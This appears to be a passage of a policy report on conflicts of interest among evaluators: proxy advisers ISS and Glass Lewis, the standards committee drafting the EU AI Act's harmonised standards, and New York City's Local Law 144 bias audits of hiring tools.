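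ISS gave Li a list of its consulting clients but barred him from using it for research. He therefore treated the 1,000 largest companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, as likely clients, and the smaller ones as the comparison group. He measured how ISS's recommendations changed in each group after Glass Lewis began its coverage, then subtracted the change at small companies from the change at large ones. For example, if ISS's opposition to pay plans had risen by six percentage points at large companies and by two at small ones, the estimate would be four points. The subtraction removes any change in ISS's standards that affected both groups equally.

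| Type of vote | Change in ISS's advice at likely clients, relative to other companies |
|---|---|
| Shareholders' proposals | Support up 11.9 percentage points |
| Management's governance proposals | Opposition up 2.7 points |
| Pay plans | Opposition up 4.3 points |
| Changes to the company's capital, such as new shares | Opposition up 2.9 points |
| Uncontested elections of directors | No clear change |

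ISS became tougher on the managers of likely clients once a rival adviser covered the same companies, which suggests that it had been lenient before. Larcker and Tayan reverse this finding in their summary, where they describe ISS as becoming more favourable to its clients. The pattern across types of vote also fits Li's explanation. Both advisers had well-known rules for uncontested director elections, so investors could already predict the right recommendation and ISS had less room to favour anyone.

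ISS normally opposed 19 per cent of pay plans, so an extra 4.3 points, or about one more plan in every 23, is an increase of more than a fifth. When ISS opposes a plan of this kind, investors' support is about 17 points lower.

The study's main weakness is that it identifies ISS's likely consulting clients by their size. Lux and colleagues conclude that the earlier leniency was commercially motivated, but ISS could have had another reason to toughen its advice at large companies. Its investor clients hold the most stock in these companies and follow them most closely, so a new competitor might have made ISS work harder on them even if it had no consulting arm. Li got similar results with a different size threshold, but that does not separate size from client status. He also checked whether Glass Lewis's choice of companies could explain the findings, and found no sign that it did. ISS's list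 of consulting clients could settle most of the remaining doubt, and Lux and colleagues want ISS to be required to publish it.

Competition from Glass Lewis appears to have made ISS stricter, whereas competition from Fitch appears to have made credit ratings more generous. This is probably because Glass Lewis competed for investors' business, while Fitch competed for the business of the companies being rated. Glass Lewis also had no corporate clients of its own to protect. Some of ISS's smaller rivals were pleased with Li's findings at first, but then began to complain that the findings might give the industry a bad image.

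A 2021 theoretical model by Ma and Xiong supports the concern. It shows how an adviser's conflicts of interest can bias its recommendations and make companies less valuable, because shareholders who vote on slanted advice can approve plans that cost them money. The model shows that this harm is possible, but evidence that it happened at ISS has to come from studies such as Li's.

### The case for the advisers

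Many of the critics are managers whom the advisers have judged. The best-known is Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, who has called proxy advisers inaccurate and complained of their "undue influence". Proxy advisers have recommended votes against his pay and against his serving as both chairman and chief executive, so he has an interest in the outcome, though his complaints could still be right.

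The counts of proxy advisers' mistakes call for the same caution. The American Council for Capital Formation, a free-market think tank, found 107 filings from 2016 to 2018 in which companies disputed a proxy adviser's work, alleging 39 factual errors and 51 analytical ones. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents the advisers' customers, responds that most of these were disagreements about method. Even if every allegation were correct, the numbers would be small for three years of advice on thousands of companies.

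Agreement with an adviser may also reflect a client's own instructions. In 2025 ISS ran about 480 custom voting policies, and a client that follows one is following a view it helped to write. Other investors may have read the standard guidelines, found them sensible and seen no reason to pay for a second opinion. An investor can also use the recommendations as a filter and study only the few items the adviser flags. This defence is weaker for Rose's 114 institutions, unless their policies almost never led them to depart from the standard advice.

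Each proxy adviser gives the same standard advice to a large and varied group of clients, even on questions where reasonable investors differ. In 2024 AtriCure, a medical device company, asked shareholders to protect its officers from some lawsuits, as a recent change in Delaware law allowed. ISS recommended voting for the proposal and Glass Lewis recommended voting against it, though neither had made an obvious mistake. Glass Lewis has said that from the 2027 proxy season it will stop issuing single standard recommendations and tailor its advice to each client.

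It is unclear whether the advice is good on average. Larcker and Tayan cite research that links ISS's recommendations in contested board elections to higher returns for shareholders. They also cite a 2015 study by Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, which found that shareholders reacted badly when companies changed executive pay to match ISS's guidelines. In another survey, about half of companies said they paid their chief executive less than they otherwise would, to avoid a negative recommendation. Shareholders might see the lower pay as a saving or as underpaying a good manager.

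Outsiders will now find it harder to study ISS's recommendations. ISS has removed them from the databases that academics used, and told Stanford's business library that it would offer no other access. ISS owns the record of its advice, and no rule obliges it to share that record with researchers. Li's study depended on recommendations supplied by an ISS analyst.

### Two banks leave, and the government turns hostile

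In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages $4.8 trillion, stopped using proxy advisers and switched to an in-house system that uses AI. Lux and colleagues call this the first such exit by a major investment firm. Wells Fargo, with $2.5 trillion, announced an internal system the same month, saying it wanted to "take more direct responsibility" for its votes.

Lock-in was therefore weak for these two customers. Last year's recommendations matter little to this year's votes, and companies' filings are public, so a manager with enough staff and software can start from scratch each season. The institutions that follow their adviser automatically have fewer resources. Rose's 114 managed an average of about $44 billion each, and JPMorgan alone manages nearly as much as all of them together. AI may make the research affordable for them, but many will buy the AI from an outside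 vendor.

One candidate is Broadridge, which already distributes and processes votes for more than half of public companies and mutual funds. It is developing a platform that extracts facts from company filings and leaves the judgement to the investor. Its reported accuracy is 95 per cent before human review. Lux and colleagues think this would largely remove the conflict of interest, because Broadridge would make no recommendations. But someone has to decide which facts to extract, and an investor that knows a company only through the platform would struggle to notice an omission. The investor would also depend on Broadridge for information and vote processing.

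In-house voting also brings back the conflict of interest that the SEC's 2003 shortcut addressed. A bank that lends to a company, or wants to run its pension plan, may also have to vote on the pay of the company's chief executive. Outside advice gave the bank's clients some protection against that conflict.

The two banks acted as the federal government was turning against the advisers. In an order of 11 December 2025, President Trump accused ISS and Glass Lewis of promoting political agendas. According to a White House (2025) fact sheet, the order directed the SEC to review proxy-adviser rules that touch on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or environmental, social and governance (ESG) priorities. The order also involved the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and the Labor Department.

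In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter telling ISS that it did not plan to challenge the firm's business under antitrust law. ISS had said at the time that it would not advise companies on their operations or business activities. *US Justice Department raises antitrust concerns over proxy advisers* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the department no longer considered this true, because ISS now advises companies on pay and governance, and that the department also cited the two firms' market share. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) stresses that the withdrawal was not a finding that ISS had broken the law.

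Five states have also sued ISS, accusing it of pursuing sustainability goals at investors' expense, but no court has ruled on those allegations. In September ISS (2026) went to federal court to resist an SEC subpoena for millions of lines of data on its clients' votes, calling the demand unconstitutional.

Then, on 2 December 2026, the SEC weakened the link between regulation and demand for proxy advice. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirms that a fund manager and its client can agree that the manager will not vote, or will only abstain. The guidance focuses particularly on index funds. It also says that a manager that uses a proxy adviser should review how the adviser identifies and handles its conflicts of interest. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026),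 the agency's chair also urged managers to rely less on any single source of advice.

This resembles the Dodd-Frank Act's removal of credit ratings from federal rules, since both reduce the regulatory licence. But if index funds stop voting, company managers lose the scrutiny of some of their most independent shareholders as well as the votes of funds that automatically follow proxy advisers. The SEC also cites research that found about 3 per cent of company meetings would lack enough votes to be valid if index funds stayed away.

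### Political pressure and commercial capture

Commercial capture would mean companies had gradually bought gentler treatment from ISS through consulting fees. Political pressure works through lawsuits, subpoenas and threats to an adviser's legal position. Both can discourage honest recommendations. An analyst who believes a climate proposal would benefit shareholders now has to consider whether supporting it will bring another lawsuit, much as one might once have worried about offending a consulting client.

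The two call for different remedies. Publishing the client list, or separating consulting from research, would reduce commercial bias regardless of what an adviser recommended. Some of the government's measures, by contrast, depend on what the advice says. Several states have considered or passed laws that demand extra financial justification when a recommendation involves sustainability, and federal courts have blocked some of these laws from taking effect against ISS and Glass Lewis. An adviser could comply with such a law by no longer supporting sustainability proposals, without changing its consulting business.

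The government's case also has a basis outside politics. The Justice Department raises the same concern about consulting that Li investigated, and the market share that Republican officials attribute to the two firms is real. Earlier attempts at neutral regulation failed for other reasons. The SEC adopted stricter rules for proxy advisers in 2020, then declined to enforce them, and the courts later held that it had lacked the legal authority. Lux and colleagues recommend that Congress grant that authority, which would let the SEC require disclosure without objecting to the content of the advice.

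### A duty to obtain an assessment of AI

The market for AI audits could develop in a similar way. Laws like Illinois's will create demand even for poor audits, and because there are so few qualified evaluators, a firm that enters early may set the standard method. It could then sell developers help in meeting its own criteria. Consulting and evaluation already overlap in AI, where the consultancy Accenture supplies paid evaluators to Anthropic. A regulator that accepts a firewall as sufficient would repeat what SEC staff did in 2004.

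When Glass Lewis entered the market, it could judge a company from its public filings without the company's consent, and its second opinion seems to have made ISS stricter. A new AI evaluator can also test a released model from outside, but it needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or the company's internal safeguards. Unless the law gives a second evaluator that access, the developer can decide whether anyone is able to dispute the first evaluator's findings.

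## European standards bodies and the technical rules of the AI Act

An auditor needs criteria to check an AI system against. The European Commission asked two private standards bodies to write those criteria for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system's remaining risks be "acceptable" and its training data sufficiently representative, but it contains no measure of either. That detail comes from the standards bodies' criteria, known as harmonised standards. A developer that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act.

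Developers can ignore the standards and prove their compliance some other way, but most will want the presumption of conformity that comes with following them. Developers also assess most high-risk systems themselves, without an outside auditor. A weak standard could therefore let a harmful system onto the market even if its developer followed the standard honestly.

### From request to presumption

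The EU has regulated products such as toys and medical devices in this way since 1985. Lawmakers set the essential requirements and leave the technical detail to three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, while ETSI, which specialises in telecommunications, admits companies as members. The Commission gave the AI work only to CEN and CENELEC. It reportedly thought that American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand in ETSI, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

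The Commission made its first request for standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and amended it in 2025. CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in 2021. National bodies appoint its experts, who write the drafts in five working groups. In these groups, the experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries.

When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment. Anyone from a member country can respond, even without belonging to the national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national bodies then vote, each following a position agreed in a "mirror committee" of its members. Four European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment get EU money to take part in JTC 21, but they have no vote.

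The European Commission then assesses the finished standard. It described this step in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Officials use a checklist to judge, among other things, whether the text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The presumption of compliance begins only with that citation. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

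The first standard to complete this route was EN 18286, on the quality management systems that developers of high-risk AI must have. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life cycle. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

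A management standard of this kind mostly sets out which procedures a company should have. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies' preference for processes over outcomes tends to make outcomes harder to enforce. A company could take every prescribed step to find and reduce bias in a hiring tool and still sell one that discriminates. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

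### Who sits in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent. So Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles, added people whom other members had clearly described in posts as involved, and found a few more through conference biographies.

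| Group | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives were European, but most European firms had one person each. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, and IBM also had six former employees.

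The list of 143 people is incomplete, because the Commission counted more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, including everyone on the list, companies and consultancies would make up between 39 and 68 per cent of the committee, depending on who the other 57 were. The list may also overrepresent consultants, since one looking for clients has more reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn than a civil servant does, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises membership online.

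The committee's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a membership list. Hallensleben answered questions and agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than nonprofits "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry still supplied most participants and called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". It added that JTC 21 clearly had more civil society experts than committees working on other safety laws.

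By contrast, the European Commission told the Ombudsman a year later that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half in JTC 21's survey of its own experts, which ran from March 2025. Both counts could be right, because Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, and some of the same people may have called themselves independent in the survey. Only registered participants can open the platform that holds the results, so outsiders cannot check how many experts replied or how they classified themselves. The classification matters because consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

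Some companies also have more influence than a headcount shows. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office, and so help form several of the positions that later go to a vote. One anonymous expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries in a meeting, and later realising that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the national body's agreed position, but usually has a good deal of say in it.

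The national committees whose membership is public look no more balanced. Thirty of the 52 members of the Dutch AI committee came from industry, and two of the 89 members of the British one came from civil society. An officer in another national committee said about twenty people really followed the work and at most five did the writing. With so few people writing, a company that can pay one person to draft full-time has far more influence than its single seat suggests.

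### Why it helps to arrive early

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli asked who wins when governments hand rule-making to private international bodies. They studied accounting rules and product standards, and surveyed companies in the United States and Europe. Once one body dominates a field, companies can no longer choose a friendlier one and have to compete for influence within it. The companies argue in technical terms, but they have a lot of money at stake, because those whose products already match the new standard have the least to change.

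Büthe and Mattli found that in disputes over international standards, hearing about a proposal early and presenting a single agreed position mattered more than size or technical skill, since a draft becomes harder to change once many people have accepted it. European firms did well in the two main international bodies for product standards, ISO and IEC, because each European country has one national body that informs its companies about proposals and represents their views. The American system has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and American firms more often learned of proposals too late.

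JTC 21 supports the point about timing, but American multinationals are no longer outsiders there. They have joined several European national bodies, which gives them the early information and organised representation that Büthe and Mattli thought favoured Europeans. They also had a head start, because ISO and IEC began writing AI standards before the AI Act. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of those international standards, and six of the seven worked for companies. A text that the profession already uses is a strong starting point for official rules, so AEF-1, a standard written by AI evaluators, could also matter well beyond the group that wrote it.

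The clearest test of this advantage was the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Microsoft employee who edited it was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee said that large technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. Other members objected that it covered organisations and their processes, while the Act covers products. ISO/IEC 42001 also deals with risks to the organisation, which a company could weigh against profit, whereas the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

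The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from it where necessary. The Commission separately ruled the international standard unsuitable for the Act. This process produced EN 18286, so the companies with the head start did not get the text they wanted. The argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were happy to wait, but nobody has produced evidence of deliberate delay.

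Other facts count against simple capture. Small Business Standards, one of the four EU-funded organisations, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law but do not draft standards. The Commission also decided to have its own staff assess the AI standards. It had used the consultancy EY to assess earlier harmonised standards, and EY has clients in the industry and people in JTC 21.

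These checks depend on people whom the companies can outspend. The EU's grants to the four organisations average about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover standards on every subject from toys to machinery. In *Making digital regulation work*, which reports interviews with 23 organisations, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) also found unequal participation and influence in the committees, though they were mainly concerned about start-ups. Kilian runs an AI testing company, CertifAI, so he has a commercial interest in these rules, but on this point he agrees with campaigners who want quite different ones.

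Corporate Europe Observatory asked that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude every company that sells AI, and that their knowledge would be lost. That is a fair objection to banning experts with conflicts of interest, but a much weaker one to publishing who employs each expert, which would let the experts stay.

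### Who owns a rule that has legal force

CEN and CENELEC hold the rights to what their experts write, and the national standards bodies sell the documents. While the German draft of EN 18286 was open for comment, DIN (2026) offered copies from €149.80. The standards bodies argue that sales pay for their work, and that free copies would leave them dependent on governments or on the companies with the most to gain from writing the rules.

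Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this arrangement by asking the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in case C-588/21 P, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law is. A parent or a competitor, for example, may need the standard to check whether a toy complies.

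The ruling was narrower than many people hoped, because the judges decided who may obtain the standards from the European Commission but not whether copyright can protect such texts. The Commission also interprets the ruling as applying to a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it. Under that interpretation, EN 18286 became available on request in October 2026, but nobody could have demanded a free copy while it could still be changed. The Commission says it must refuse requests for drafts and minutes because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

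It is still undecided whether the public may see those papers. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. The inquiry closed on 25 November. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of the standards meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

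American courts have dealt with a similar problem for longer, because American agencies often make a private standard binding by referring to it in a regulation. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that Peter Veeck, who ran a website in Texas, could post the building codes that two small towns had adopted as law. In 2023 another appeals court ruled for Public.Resource.Org, the same nonprofit as in the European case, against three American standards organisations. The organisations kept their copyright, but the court held that free, noncommercial posting of standards that regulators had incorporated into law was fair use.

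So an American nonprofit can republish such a standard for everyone, while the European ruling gives each person a right to request it from the Commission. The 2023 case also produced some evidence on the funding argument. Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for fifteen years, yet the three organisations could offer no economic analysis showing that this had hurt them, and sales at one of them, ASTM, had grown. This weakens the standards bodies' case but doesn't settle it for Europe, because professionals who keep buying official copies when the free version is on an activist's website may stop when they can get it from the Commission.

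### How late standards moved the law

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 three weeks before that date, and the standard gained legal effect ten weeks after it. The other standards were further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out emergency measures the two bodies had announced in October 2025. They asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned this could undermine consensus. The shortcut also leaves the final wording to fewer people, probably those whose employers can spare them.

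The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then delayed the start by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it delayed the start by 12 months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Late standards were one of the stated reasons for the delay. The regulation's preamble also cites member states' lateness in setting up their supervisory authorities and conformity assessment systems, and does not rank these reasons. Companies had also been lobbying for a delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The law did not require a delay. Developers could have complied without any standard, but lawmakers chose to spare them the added cost and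 uncertainty.

The lack of finished standards probably did more than anything else to make it acceptable to delay duties under the AI Act. The Commission originally proposed that these duties start only after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with final deadlines in 2027 and 2028. That would have given any company on the standards committee that disliked the rules a reason to work slowly. The adopted law has fixed dates, which removes most of this incentive unless companies expect another extension.

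Companies might not have enough time to apply the standards before the new deadline. Kilian and colleagues found that companies need at least 12 months to put them into practice. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If another standard appeared at the end of December 2026 and the Commission took as long to cite it, the standard would gain legal effect in early April 2027, eight months before the deadline.

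The standards bodies are only partly to blame for the delay. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, points to a tight timetable, an unusually large and varied committee, and requests for standards on matters where nobody had an established method. The first request also went out while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. Any supplier would have struggled to standardise an acceptable level of bias in two years. But when a government relies on a single supplier's product to make its law easier to follow, it has to wait if that product is late.

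### Could the Commission write the rules itself?

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is likely within a reasonable time. Developers that follow these specifications get the same presumption of compliance that standards provide. Those that do not must show that their own solution is at least as good.

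The Commission used a similar power in 2022, when it adopted common specifications for some high-risk diagnostic tests, including those for HIV. That was a narrow subject with established ways of measuring accuracy. For AI, the Commission would have to choose methods that specialists still disagree about, and it would have few people to do the work. In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Fixing those problems would take more people. However, if only a handful of JTC 21's experts do most of the writing, a modest team at the Commission might be able to replace them for one or two urgent standards.

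The Commission would also probably need permission from CEN and CENELEC to publish an unfinished draft as a common specification, because experts assign their rights to those bodies. Without permission, it would have to start again or hire outside experts, many of whom already sit in JTC 21. ETSI could also supply a specification, but the Commission originally passed it over because of who was thought to dominate it.

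In February 2026, when the standards were already late, the European Commission said it had no plan to write common specifications for AI. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate, and in the meantime might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance is quicker to produce, but following it gives developers no presumption of compliance, so they would still have to wait for the CEN and CENELEC standards.

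## New York City's hiring-bias audits

The AI Act's duties for hiring tools start in December 2027, but New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain bias audits of some of these tools since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law gave private AI auditors customers who are legally required to buy their services. Few employers have published an audit, though, probably more because the law lets them decide whether it covers them than because they pay their own auditors.

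### Who needs an audit and who buys it

Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or other AI techniques to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules interpret narrowly. Software meets this condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. Two employers can therefore rent the same CV-screening program and only one will need an audit, because the other tells its recruiters to give the score no more weight than an interview.

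For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law. Those who knew how it was drafted said that AI companies and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition. In the last round of public comments, civil society groups warned that employers would use the "substantially assist" test to exempt themselves, but the city kept the test.

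An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The employer chooses and pays the auditor and controls publication. The tool's developer usually holds the data the auditor needs, but it has no duties under the law because the city has little power over companies based elsewhere. Some developers buy audits anyway, and their customers post them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. It has no central collection of audits that the public can search.

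### The impact ratio and its gaps

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Federal agencies use a rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although it might face a case under federal law.

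Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large difference among the top candidates. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, made up of 150 men and 50 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

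Missing data can matter just as much. If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.9. But if another 500 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women would be 270 out of 1,500, or 18 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that in the worst case 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, they also divided them among the groups in proportion to the known applicants, and the figure fell to 28 per cent.

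The audits can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often excludes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. They do not have to cover age or disability. They also do not compare the tool with human recruiters, so a candidate who sees a poor ratio cannot tell whether a person would have been fairer.

Readers may learn little about an employer even from the ratios it publishes. Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often cannot tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the results. When there is too little real data, auditors can use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16 per cent of reports relied on test data, and that some of this data was scores produced by a random-number generator.

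### How many employers complied

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections.

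| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These low figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent notices only to applicants, whereas the students did not apply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. The sample also favours professional jobs. It included employers already known to have posted audits, which may have raised the count slightly.

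A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues had similar results. By November 2024, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Employers that keep using a tool subject to the law must renew the audit every year, but they found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### What the state found when it checked the city

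In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement, which it called "ineffective". The city had examined 32 companies that had posted audits and identified one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned auditors' independence as well as data, methods and publication. The city had taken the 32 names from researchers who had already found the audits online, so these companies had at least tried to comply.

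The city relied mainly on complaints to find other violators, but rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved. Complaining was also difficult. When state auditors tested the city's telephone hotline, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They wrote for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

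The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did, whereas Wright and colleagues had blamed the law for giving it no such power. The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to search proactively for violators, to study why it received so few complaints or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found.

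The department has since become more aggressive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given him more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, told companies in November 2026 to list their hiring tools before the department contacted them. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how such tools affect employees.

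Adding inspectors will help less if employers can still avoid the law by giving a score slightly less weight. State legislators have proposed broader bills, and Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, notes that some would let applicants sue developers as well as employers. The city might not need to wait for the state, since the department set the narrow tests for "substantially assist" in its own rules and could presumably rewrite them.

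### The auditors and their other services

Companies were already buying audits of hiring tools before the law required them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) describes two disputed examples. The developer pymetrics advertised a "third-party audit" that it had paid for and its own employees had co-written. HireVue, another developer, made readers accept a non-disclosure agreement before they could see its audit, and critics said the company had misrepresented the results.

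Local Law 144 attracted specialist firms. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports. Another audit firm, Eticas, built software to automate compliance. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the software and the law's shortcomings.

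The firms that Groves and colleagues interviewed prepared clients for audits, conducted audits, advised on how to fix the problems found, or certified that another firm had done an audit properly. Many did more than one of these jobs. They also sold ethics training, legal advice and software, and two interviewees said such work paid better than the audit. ISS had a similar reason to value consulting clients, but it at least kept its analysts behind a firewall.

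To count as independent under the law, an auditor mainly needs to have no financial stake in the employer or the tool. The law doesn't stop an auditor from working for an existing client or selling it advice, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Auditors also need no licence, although some American states now plan to register them. According to the interviews, some employers used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor. Several auditors wanted looser rules, and one said that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. That may be true, but the auditor then has to judge data it helped to organise.

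Getting the data was often the hardest part. Developers cited trade secrets, and non-disclosure agreements stopped some employers from sharing their data. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but denied ever doing so.

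Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Employers have good reason to withhold a low ratio, because it could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's penalties. Auditors also believed that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. This suggests that employers hide bad results. In the larger collection, however, 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers do publish some bad results.

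### Bad incentives or a narrow law?

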